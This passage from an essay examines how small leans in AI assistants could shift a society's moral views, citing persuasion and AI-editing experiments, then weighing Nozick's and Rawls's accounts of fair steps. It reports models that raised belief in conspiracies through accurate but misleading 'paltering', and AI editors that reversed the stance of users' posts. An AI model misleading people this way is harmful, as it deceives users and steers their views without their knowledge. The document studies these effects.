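Readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47, and readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The deliberate liberal framing raised the average to 3.67, so the unintended lean of the ordinary AI summaries was about half as strong. The conservative framing lowered the average to 3.36.

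A tenth of a point is a small shift. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance to one that leans somewhat liberal, which seems generous, since both averages are about halfway between the two labels. They found no significant difference between the ordinary AI summaries and Wikipedia among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. The experiment covered two events and one model, and people answered the questions after reading each summary, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Participants also read summaries rather than having a conversation, which might have a larger effect, as the autocomplete experiments suggest.

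A deeper difficulty is that Wikipedia's editors also decide what to include and what to leave out, so the gap between the two summaries doesn't show which of them was fair. If Wikipedia's account of the strike is slightly too harsh on the strikers, the AI's version might be a correction. The experiment can show only that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave people with different opinions. Measuring the meat assistant's lean against an encyclopedia or a panel of philosophers would raise the same problem.

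A rater who checked one of the ordinary summaries would find that it was accurate, answered the reader's request, and made no attempt to persuade. The rater could object only to selective emphasis, which is easier to see across many summaries. Further analyses showed a pattern of this kind in the model policy. GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

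These two experiments give some support to the view that a small lean makes almost no difference to anyone. With accurate summaries, the lean's effect was about as small as an experiment of that size could detect. With the thinking partners it was larger, but the researchers could no longer detect it by the next dilemma. Still, both experiments found an effect, and they found it in exchanges that most people would be happy to have.

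### Would a rule of accuracy be enough?

The most obvious rule for an AI system that discusses contested questions is not to say anything false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this rule in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Before and after the discussion, participants rated how likely the theory was on a scale from 0 to 100.

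In the first of three studies, a version of the model with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. In the second study, the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8.

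So the rule helped a good deal. With it in place, the model didn't really try in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Participants in such conversations came away believing the theory less. Even when the model kept to its task, it was less persuasive than it had been without the rule.

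Belief still rose, and the rise can be explained without false statements. Costello and colleagues used a second AI system to check 95,705 claims from the conversations. In the third study, the claims for the theories scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average, and the claims against them scored 91. The model could mislead people by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context or putting true statements side by side so that they implied a false one, which psychologists call *paltering*. Participants in the first two studies didn't seem to hold it against the model. They rated the AI that promoted a theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, with stronger arguments and no more bias.

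A fact-checker going through such a conversation line by line would pass it, but a rater who knew the subject might not, because she could compare the overall impression with what happened. Every statement about a building's collapse may be true, but someone who comes away thinking that the government planted explosives has been misled. The experiment uses conspiracy theories because most of them are very probably false, so it is usually clear which direction of belief change is wrong.

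The meat question has no such check, and the rule of accuracy would probably also be weaker there because both sides have plenty of true things to say. Many farm animals suffer, and many families depend on farming them. The rule worked against conspiracy theories partly because most of the facts contradicted them. On meat, an assistant could follow the rule perfectly and never run out of material for the extra argument. The summaries of the Seattle strike fit this prediction, since they were accurate under every framing and moved opinion in both directions.

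A stricter rule could require the overall impression to be accurate, as well as each statement. That would rule out paltering about explosives. But when applied to meat, it would have the same problem as the objective standards of manipulation, because a company would first have to decide how strong each side's case is.

### From one person in an experiment to a country

Participants in these experiments were in an unusual position because they heard one side from one source, usually answered questions straight away, and had no chance to argue with anybody else in between. In Costello and colleagues' first study, after the model had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. Ben's brother-in-law may do something similar for Ben, but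 he can only correct what he can identify. If the AI leans toward one side by giving an extra sound argument for it, there is no false claim for him to correct.

The participants were also easier to move than many people would be. Costello and colleagues kept only those who had rated their theory between 25 and 75, and Teng's team chose scenes that an earlier group of raters had placed near the middle of the scale. The effects are probably smaller on settled convictions, such as a longtime cattle farmer's views on the ethics of meat, although most of the change in a country's moral views may come from people who were undecided.

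People's answers on a scale may also differ from what they do. The Hong Kong participants changed their ratings of immorality much more reliably than their views on punishment. Rahman's team recorded the advice that people wrote but did not score which course of action it favoured, so we don't know whether the shift towards personal concerns led anyone to advise taking the job in the other city. In the meat example, people who think eating meat is wrong often keep eating it.

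None of the follow-ups lasted longer than 16 days, while the lean in the example acts over ten years. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, calls its effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, because each participant read only two summaries. Small effects might add up over the years, or they might fade between conversations, as the change in value priorities did, or rival influences might cancel them.

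People in a country also talk to one another, which experimenters try to prevent. Someone the assistant has influenced may pass the influence on to friends who never use it, or her friends may talk her out of it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* studies this step with a mathematical model of opinions spreading through a social network and with simulations on data from real networks. In the model, biases that an AI adds to people's messages can grow as they spread. This result is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it depends on assumptions about how people respond to one another, and nobody has tested it in an actual society.

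The experiment would be difficult to run because it needs a group of people whom the influence has not reached. When almost everyone in a country uses the same assistant or is close to someone who does, there is hardly any such group. Researchers who found that many more people now thought eating meat was wrong would have to separate the effect of the assistant's lean from the effects of documentaries, food prices and good arguments that people would have heard anyway.

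## Do many small influences add up or cancel out?

Suppose one conversation with the assistant in the meat example moves a user's view by 0.02 standard deviations. That is a seventh of the gap Shu and colleagues found between readers of AI-written history and readers of Wikipedia. No user would notice it, and an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect it reliably. Whether 100 million such changes matter depends mainly on how many are in the same direction.

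### Pushes that cancel and pushes that don't

In the first case, chance decides the direction. Each time somebody asks about meat, a coin toss determines whether the reply includes an extra argument for or against eating it, and the user's view moves by 0.02 standard deviations in that direction. Most of these pushes cancel out in the national average. A hundred million tosses almost never split exactly in half, but the surplus on one side is typically about 10,000, the square root of the number of tosses. Spread over the whole country, that surplus moves the average by 0.000002 standard deviations.

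Real conversations fall somewhere between coin tosses and complete uniformity. Let d be the size of each push, N the number of people, and r the correlation between the pushes on any two of them. If r is 0, we learn nothing about Ben's push from knowing which way Ana's reply pushed her. If r is 1, everyone is pushed the same way, though we may not know beforehand which way.

To find how far the average typically moves, add up all the pushes and square the total. The square contains N products of one person's push with itself, each equal to d², and N(N − 1) products of two different people's pushes, which come to rd² on average. Dividing by N² turns the squared total into a squared average, and taking the square root gives the result:

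typical shift in the average = d × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

The term (1 − r)/N is what remains of the pushes that cancel, and it shrinks towards zero as more people use the assistant. The other term, r, stays the same however many people there are. With d at 0.02 and N at 100 million, the shift depends almost entirely on r:

| Correlation between pushes (r) | Typical shift in the average (standard deviations) | Change on an evenly divided question (percentage points) | People who change sides |
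|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000002 | 0.00008 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 800,000 |

The last two columns assume that opinions follow a bell curve. In an evenly divided country, about 0.8 per cent of people are then within 0.02 standard deviations of the midpoint on the side they are being pushed away from, and a fully shared lean moves them across. These people were almost undecided, and the assistant moved them as far as it moved everyone else. On a question that divides the country 90 to 10, fewer people are near the dividing line, and the same push moves about 350,000 of them across.

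A small lean is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. If an assistant gives the extra argument to the case against meat 55 per cent of the time, 55 of every 100 pushes go one way and 45 the other, a surplus of 10. The average therefore moves by a tenth of d, and a tenth is the square root of 0.01. (Strictly, r is 0.01 only for someone who doesn't know in advance which side the assistant favours.) Ana would need about 780 replies to detect a lean of this size, but a single round of conversations would move 80,000 people across the line.

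The average across N people with a pairwise correlation of r varies as much as the average across N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent people. With r at 0.01, a country of 100 million is therefore equivalent to about 100 independent people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which AI agents bet on forecasting questions. The errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten got 67.6 per cent of its forecasts right, no better than the 70.2 per cent that one agent got alone.

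So r decides whether the country moves, and a single reply can't reveal it.

### Do different assistants lean the same way?

If everybody asks the same leaning assistant, r is close to 1 on that question. Several assistants with unrelated leans would reduce the overall shift, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If three equally popular assistants each leaned in a direction chosen by coin toss, the shift would still typically be 58 per cent of what a single assistant produces, because leans cancel well only when there are many independent ones.

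Their leans are probably not independent either. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used requests based on those of real users to have eight language models from four families write essays, blog posts, poems and other texts on 212 political issues. Although the prompts named each issue neutrally, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on at least 70 per cent of the issues. The researchers also scored how much each pair of models differed, from 0 if the two took each stance as often as each other to 1 if their stances never overlapped. Averaged over all the issues, the least similar pair scored 0.02.

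Some of that agreement is welcome, such as agreement about domestic violence. But the models also agreed on contested matters, and favoured gender-inclusive language, for example. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, the only model tested that came mainly from China, was often neutral about the country's internet restrictions, while the others were critical. The researchers ran these tests in November 2024, and newer models may differ more from one another.

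Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, someone who consults all three models gets about 1.2 independent opinions. Moral questions have no known outcomes, so nobody can measure errors on them this way. Models that make the same mistakes about elections also do not necessarily favor the same side on eating meat.

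We shouldn't read much into any exact value of r. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we would expect from independent models and on which models and questions we include. A test full of questions like the one about domestic violence will make any set of assistants look alike. The conclusion of the meat example doesn't depend on a precise value, though, because in a country of 100 million, the shared part of the push outweighs what is left of the random part as soon as r exceeds about one in 100 million.

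### When AI edits what people say to one another

The cases so far involve AI influencing each person separately, but people also hear from one another, and an AI system may have edited what they hear. For more than two years, for instance, LinkedIn offered users an AI tool to improve their posts. Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues studied such edits in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models from five families to improve people's Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. They also had the models turn single-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and the death penalty, into posts. The researchers instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

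The researchers used five automatic classifiers to score each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, the classifiers matched the human labels on about 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the arguments. On nearly every topic, the edits tended to shift texts towards one side, and it was mostly the same side across model families. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, the models tended to shift texts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

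Some edits reversed a post's position. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, edited posts against feminism to improve them, the classifiers rated 61 per cent of the results as supporting it, while fewer than 1 per cent of the posts in favour became opposed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19 per cent and about 1 per cent. One of the Qwen models took a post asking whether the country was really desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president and turned it into a tribute to experience. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded these reversals from their main analysis, since few users would publish them, and still found the bias in the remaining posts.

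No human readers checked these scores, and a few of the examples are doubtful, such as a post that only lists three biblical commandments but counts as opposition to atheism. But classifier mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce so many more reversals in one direction than the other.

The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic, and the opinions in those statements only moderately predicted the bias in its edits (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the statements were favourable but the edits were unfavourable. Asking the meat assistant for its opinion might therefore reveal little about how its edits lean.

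Users could undo the AI's influence by correcting its edits, but they seldom do. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals, then gave them an AI-written version to edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, and in 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. Readers who didn't know whether AI had helped judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when it had. In follow-up studies, a warning didn't make writers edit more, and instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the effect.

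Three leading models (Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT) all exaggerated people's views in this way, but this could have almost no effect on a country's average opinion. An assistant that makes opponents of meat sound more opposed also makes its defenders sound keener. If readers move equally towards whatever they read, the two effects cancel out in an evenly divided country. In a country divided 60 to 40, a fifth of the push remains, in the majority's favour. People might still end up further apart, which is a separate problem, but an influence that all assistants share has its full effect on the average only if it favours the same side whoever is writing.

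### How a bias can grow as it spreads

To work out what biased edits would do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone has a starting opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by combining their starting opinion with the average of what they see their neighbours post:

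new opinion = k × starting opinion + (1 − k) × average of neighbours' edited posts

The number k measures stubbornness, and someone with a k of 1 would never change their opinion. An edit keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed position, which is the same for everybody. With the edit included in the rule, each new opinion is a weighted average of three positions. The starting opinion has weight k, the neighbours' real opinions have weight (1 − k)m, and the AI's fixed position has weight (1 − k)(1 − m). If k is 0.3 and m is 0.9, those weights are 30, 63 and 7 per cent. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor". Everyone's opinion changes as if the whole country shared one extra acquaintance, whose own opinion stayed fixed and had a 7 per cent weight in theirs.

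Suppose people in a country argue about eating meat in posts that an AI edits. Their average opinion starts at 50 on a scale where 100 means firmly against eating meat, and the AI's position is fixed at 100. Editing moves each post a tenth of the way to the AI's position, so at first it adds 5 points to the average post. People then form new opinions by giving the posts a weight of 0.7 and their starting opinions a weight of 0.3, which raises the average by 3.5 points. In the second round they write from their new opinions, the AI edits their posts again, and the average rises by a further 2.2 points, then by 1.4 in the third. Each gain is 63 per cent of the one before, and the average settles at about 59.5. The total shift of 9.5 points is 1.9 times the 5 points that editing first added.

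The general formula for this multiple, the amplification factor, is

(1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)(1 − m))

The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much total influence on others as others have on them, as among friends who influence each other equally. If k, the weight people give their own starting opinion, is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If k is 0.5 and the editing is the same, the factor is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.9. The average then settles at 54.5, so the network slightly damps the bias. When m is 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if k is below about 0.47, and when k is 0.5 or more, no amount of editing produces a factor above 1. Nobody knows what k is for a country's views on meat.

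The factor measures how much the shift grows, not its size. Heavier editing lowers the factor, because neighbours' real opinions then carry less weight from round to round, but it makes the shift larger. If the AI replaced half of each opinion instead of a tenth, the factor when k is 0.3 would fall to about 1.1, but the average would rise by 27 points.

The researchers also ran simulations without these simplifying conditions. They used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links, gave the users invented starting opinions, and had AI edit the posts of a fraction of them, often 60 per cent. The simulated edits followed the pattern of Gemma's real ones. On abortion, the average opinion started on the "against" side and stayed there without AI. As more users adopted the AI, the average moved towards "in favour", the direction of Gemma's bias. Simulations on Facebook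 and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, meaning the change a single pass of editing would make to everybody's starting opinion. This is the largest multiple across many settings and is not a forecast. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 is possible only if people give their own starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less, so it probably describes a very impressionable population. The shift itself was largest where starting opinions were almost evenly balanced and the AI favoured the minority.

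The results also depend on how people react. In one variant, people became less stubborn as those around them disagreed with them more, and less likely to use the AI as their own views became stronger. The average view moved further in the direction of the AI's bias when disagreement reduced stubbornness less and when people with strong views gave up the AI more readily, the opposite of what one might expect.

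### What could shrink the effect, or hide it

The effect of repeated conversations also depends on how much wears off between them. Ana asks roughly forty times in ten years. If each conversation moved her by 0.02 standard deviations and nothing wore off, she would move 0.8 standard deviations in total, and a country of people like her that began evenly divided would end up 79 per cent against eating meat. If half of the accumulated effect wore off between conversations, the total would never exceed 0.04 (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 and so on), and the country would move by 1.6 percentage points. If only a tenth wore off each time, the total would approach 0.2, or about 8 points.

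The total could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 29 points, depending on how quickly an influence fades, and nobody has measured that over the months between Ana's conversations. Rahman's team found that their shift had gone by the next dilemma, while the changed verdicts in Teng's experiment lasted two weeks. The network equations don't address this, because in them the AI edits every post in every round. They also keep people's starting opinions fixed, so if the editing stopped, the country would drift back to where it would have been without AI. A real country might not, because children who grew up reading edited posts could form their starting opinions from them.

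Other influences offset an assistant's lean only if they push against it. Documentaries, sermons and arguments at dinner move people in all directions, and to the extent that they are unrelated to one another, they cancel out on average and leave the effect of the shared lean unchanged. A campaign by farmers' groups can offset a lean against meat because it pushes consistently the other way, and so can a rival assistant with the opposite lean. If 60 million people used an assistant that leaned against meat and 40 million used one that leaned equally far in favour, the average view would move only a fifth as far as it would if all 100 million used the first.

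Unrelated influences can make the lean hard to see. To detect a change of 0.8 points between two opinion polls, a pollster would need about 61,000 people in each. Spiro looked for an accumulated effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, forecasts moved towards what the AI models would have predicted, but no further than would be expected from people learning more about the events. His test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. The site's forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because they were much more accurate than the models were.

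The network results concern edited posts, whereas users of the meat assistant ask their questions in private. When Ana talks to her brother about meat, he hears her own words. The same equation can describe her case if we treat the assistant as a real neighbour with a tenth of the influence that others have on her. But this assistant presents both sides with a slight tilt, so its fixed position might be 55 rather than 100. With k at 0.3, the country's average would then rise from 50 to about 51. If the average were already 70, the assistant would pull it down, which we would not expect from an assistant that always gives the case against meat an extra argument. The equation describes a pull towards a fixed point, and it isn't clear that a slight tilt works that way.

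The equations may understate the effect of editing in one respect, because they include only its effect on readers. Biased suggestions can also change the writer's own views, as they did in the autocomplete experiments and in an earlier experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023).

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) describes a simulation closer to private chats, with 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over several rounds, each simulated person exchanged views with someone else in the group and, in some versions, also consulted a chatbot. A chatbot that agreed or disagreed with people had more influence if it knew their profile. A neutral chatbot had a considerably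 stronger effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider suggest this is because similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

That result is relevant to the two imagined countries, one with lively public debate and the other where nearly everyone asks the assistant in private. If it holds for real people, the same replies could have more effect where people rarely meet anyone who disagrees with them, though a neutral chatbot might do those people good. But language models played both the people and the chatbot, and the models may find a chatbot's arguments more convincing than real people do.

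## If every step is fair, must the result be fair?

Suppose the assistant's lean moved the country's view on meat by nearly thirty percentage points, the most the arithmetic allows, and nobody can find fault with any of the conversations. One could argue that nobody has grounds to complain about the result. Political philosophers have debated the same argument about money for fifty years.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter of a million

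In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. His *just-steps principle* is that "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". He compared this to logic, where valid inferences from true premises lead to a true conclusion however long the chain, and he thought that fair exchanges preserve justice in the same way. The steps must actually have happened, so a thief isn't entitled to his loot just because his victims might have given it to him.

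Nozick's best-known example starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks is just, such as equal shares for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. Over a season, a million people come to watch him, each happily dropping a quarter into a box with his name on it. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The reader has already agreed that the money belonged to the fans, and the fans chose to spend some of it on basketball. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asks who could complain. If nobody can, then keeping wealth in a required pattern means continually stopping people from spending their fair shares as they like, or taking back what others chose to give.

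Others draw a different lesson from the same story. De Marneffe (2024), discussing David Schmidtz's book *Living Together*, uses the story to illustrate how people can deal justly with one another in a society that is not just. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to the claim about those who stayed at home, because what people can do with their money depends partly on how much others have. They may therefore end up worse off even if they still have all their money.

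The principle applies to influence almost unchanged. If each person was persuaded fairly, nobody can complain about where the society ended up. The 100 million users of the meat assistant asked their questions freely, read sound arguments and made up their own minds. To keep the country evenly divided, somebody would have had to stop them asking or argue them back afterwards. Nozick joked that a socialist society would have to forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults. A government that tried to preserve a balance of opinion would have to forbid adults from persuading each other, which seems much worse than forbidding them to trade.

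The argument requires a fair starting point as well as fair steps, and nobody has shown that the country had one. Advertising, school dinners and parents' habits had already influenced people's views on meat before the assistant arrived. A defender can avoid this problem by claiming only that fair steps add no new unfairness.

The other condition is harder to meet, because every step must be fair, not just nearly fair. In logic, if each of a hundred inferences in a chain is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them are right may be only 37 per cent. Someone who thinks the extra argument in each reply is a fault, but too small to matter, is treating nearly fair steps as fair, and Nozick's principle doesn't guarantee that such steps lead to a fair result. The assistant can therefore rely on the principle only if the lean is no fault at all. To give the principle its best chance, suppose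 from here on that the assistant gives each side exactly the room it deserves.

### How fair steps can undo their own fairness

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was Nozick's main target, replied in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978). The *basic structure* is his term for how a society's major institutions, including its constitution, forms of property, economy and the family, fit together. He thought that a theory of justice should begin with this structure before turning to what individuals owe one another in particular dealings.

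One of his reasons directly answers the Chamberlain argument. An agreement is fair only under certain conditions, such as that neither party is desperate and both have other options. Many separate agreements, together with luck and inheritance, gradually change those conditions. Imagine a town where everyone starts with a similar plot of land. Some families do well and buy out their neighbours, who are glad to sell. Two generations later, a young couple rents a house from the only landlord left. Nobody along the way has cheated anyone, and the lease may have the same terms as one that two equals signed sixty years before, but the couple had no real choice. As *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) summarises the argument, people can follow all the ordinary rules of fair exchange and still produce inequalities that "undermine the freedom and fairness of those very transactions".

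Rawls also thought that stricter rules for individuals would not help. A farmer selling his plot would have to know who else was selling and what the town would look like in sixty years to avoid contributing to the problem. Rawls therefore proposed a division of labour in which institutions such as taxation keep adjusting the *background conditions*, the social circumstances that make individual exchanges fair, so that people are free to make the deals they like.

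The same could happen to moral views. When Ana first asks the assistant about eating meat, she has many other views to compare its answer with. Her newspaper has a food columnist and a letters page where farmers and vegetarians argue, and several of her friends have opinions. If the assistant left out something important, she would probably hear about it from one of them.

She and everyone else soon find that the assistant is quicker than the letters page and more patient than their friends, and the friends gradually get out of the habit of arguing. The newspaper has 50,000 subscribers and needs 30,000 to survive. If 5 per cent leave each year because they can now ask their questions elsewhere, it has about 29,900 after ten years and closes. The subscribers who left did nothing wrong, but those who stayed lose their paper too. So it isn't true that everyone who kept out of the exchange still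 has what they had.

Ana's daughter then asks the same question and gets the same accurate, balanced reply as her mother. But if the assistant has missed something, the daughter has no easy way to find out. A rater comparing the two transcripts would have to give them the same mark, because the only difference is what else mother and daughter could have read or heard.

Nozick's answer to arguments of this kind was that a choice from poor options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options had a right to do what they did. He illustrated this with 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree on which partners are most desirable. The couples pair off from the top until only the last man and woman remain, and each must marry the other or nobody. They may wish that others had chosen differently, but nobody has forced them into anything. By the same reasoning, Ana's daughter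 consults the assistant voluntarily even if she no longer has anywhere else to go, because the departing subscribers had a right to cancel.

This seems right about voluntariness. But influence can be unfair even when the person chose to listen, since someone can freely consult a liar. The daughter's complaint, if she has one, is that she is poorly placed to judge what she hears, and it doesn't help her that everyone who contributed to her position acted within their rights.

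Nozick also placed a limit on his own principle. He thought that nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, and that the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because the others dry up. That owner acquired his property fairly and did not cause the others to dry up, yet his rights shrink because of what happened around him. Nozick expected such cases to be rare in a free market, and his test was whether people end up worse off than if nobody had taken the resource into private ownership. It isn't obvious that Ana's daughter is worse off overall, since she has a better-informed adviser than most people have ever had. But even Nozick did not think that the history of an exchange always settled whether its result was fair.

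The story about the newspaper assumes that assistants replace newspapers and arguments at dinner, but they might instead send people back to the newspaper and give them more to argue about. Rawls's argument shows how fair conversations could gradually weaken the conditions that make them fair, but researchers would have to find out whether this is happening.

*The Limits of Background Justice* points out that the argument also can't establish how widely the special rules for background conditions should apply, because anyone who uses it has to decide beforehand whose dealings are in question. In Rawls's case, this matters for debates about global justice. It matters for commercial assistants too, because they have users in many countries and the argument can't establish whether lively debate in one country makes up for a lack of debate in another.

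### Is an opinion anything like a share of property?

The comparison with property looks weak in one respect. People can have a claim to a fair share of their society's wealth, but nobody is entitled to a particular spread of opinion. If 70 per cent of the country comes to think that eating meat is wrong, the other 30 per cent have no claim to more supporters.

Rawls didn't want wealth to follow a fixed pattern, so this objection isn't a serious one. Once the background conditions are in place and people keep to the rules, he accepts whatever distribution results. He and Nozick agree that one can't judge whether a distribution is just from the numbers alone, but they disagree about which facts belong to its history. A critic of the assistant can take the same position on opinion. She can hold that people should form their views in conditions where they can tell a good argument from a bad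 one, without saying how many of them ought to oppose eating meat.

Another difference is that sharing a belief doesn't use it up. Chamberlain's fans have 25 cents less after they pay him, whereas Ana can convince Ben that eating meat is wrong and still believe it herself. Attention, however, is limited, and an hour spent with the assistant is an hour not spent on the letters page. The company's audience is therefore the better parallel to Chamberlain's fortune. Each user gives the company a few minutes, a fair exchange for a useful answer, and the company ends up with most of a country's attention to moral questions. No columnist has a right to readers, just as other players had no right to the fans' quarters. But Rawls was concerned with how large fortunes affect the terms on which everyone else deals, and a large audience can raise the same concern.

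Beliefs also need continued scrutiny in a way that property does not. On Nozick's account, if Chamberlain acquired his money fairly, he still owns it whatever happens later. But Ben's view that eating meat is wrong ought to respond to new arguments for as long as he holds it. He may have formed it fairly in the first year, when his brother-in-law was there to contradict him, and still hold it ten years later only because he no longer meets anyone who contradicts him. The just-steps principle covers how he acquired the view but not how he keeps it.

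The hardest objection for Rawls's side is that the society may have learned something. In the middle of the eighteenth century, few Europeans outside the slave trade gave it much thought, and fewer opposed it. A hundred years later the case for it had largely collapsed in Britain, and almost nobody now thinks its defenders deserved a guaranteed hearing so that the public could keep weighing both sides. When people get better arguments, they tend to agree more, and fewer are left to write in support of the losing side. On this view, the vanished letters page is a normal result of a successful argument, and if each of 100 million people gave up meat for a good reason, we could ask nothing more of their society.

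John Stuart Mill, a leading defender of free discussion, accepted part of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He expected agreement to grow as humanity improved. He also thought that people stop understanding why a belief is true once they no longer have to defend it, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute for real opponents. An AI assistant that argues well for either side on request might be that substitute, and a better one than most newspaper letters pages. So praising diversity of opinion is not enough to answer the objection.

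But it does assume that if every person responded well to the reasons they had, then the society as a whole responded well. Philosophers of science have shown why that inference is unsound.

### When careful people make an unreliable group

In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks proved in a mathematical model that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa. In the model, inquirers repeatedly choose between options of unknown quality, and each sees their own results and their neighbours'. "Rational" is used narrowly here, to mean roughly that the person or group ends up choosing the best option in the long run. A method that would lead someone working alone to the best option may not lead a group to it, even if everyone in the group uses that method.

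Zollman had already found something similar in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In a small version of the model, six doctors choose between two treatments. They know that the old one cures half of all patients. The new one cures 60 per cent, but the doctors know only that it cures either 60 or 40 per cent. Each doctor starts 65 per cent confident that the new treatment is better, treats one patient per round, and uses whichever treatment currently looks better to them.

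A cure is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is good as if it is bad, so each cure multiplies a doctor's odds that it is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the odds start at 65 to 35, they drop below even once the doctor has seen two more failures than cures, and a careful doctor then goes back to the old treatment.

If every doctor instead sees every result, and four of the first six patients fail to recover, all six doctors will have seen two more failures than cures and will give up the new treatment. They will never return to it, because the old treatment's results give them no information about the new one. The chance of four or more failures in the first round is about 18 per cent, so nearly one such group in five abandons the better treatment after that round.

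Next, the doctors sit in a ring, and each sees only their own result and those of the two people beside them. If the patients of doctors one to four fail to recover and the other two get better, doctors two and three have each seen three failures and give up on the new treatment. The other four have each seen at least one cure and carry on. In later rounds doctors two and three can still watch a neighbour use the new treatment, and since it really is better, they will probably come back to it. All six doctors give up in the first round only if none of the six patients recovers, which has a chance of about 0.4 per cent.

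In both groups the doctors reason well from honest evidence. The connected group gets misleading evidence by chance, and then it stops collecting the kind that would correct it. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree, but they agreed on the better option more often. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) compares this to the history of stomach ulcers. Researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a big study in 1954 failed to find any, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. The paper also found that stubbornness can help a group in the same way as poor communication, provided the group doesn't have too much of both. A doctor who keeps using the new treatment after the evidence has turned against it is perhaps a poor reasoner, but her results can correct her colleagues' mistake. Ben's brother-in-law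 may be helping in a similar way.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that limited communication helps only when learning is hard because the group is small, results are few, or the options differ only slightly. If each of the six doctors treats ten patients per round instead of one, the connected group's chance of giving up after the first round falls from 18 per cent to about 4, and with a hundred patients each it is negligible. For questions with plenty of clear evidence, it is best to share all of it with everyone.

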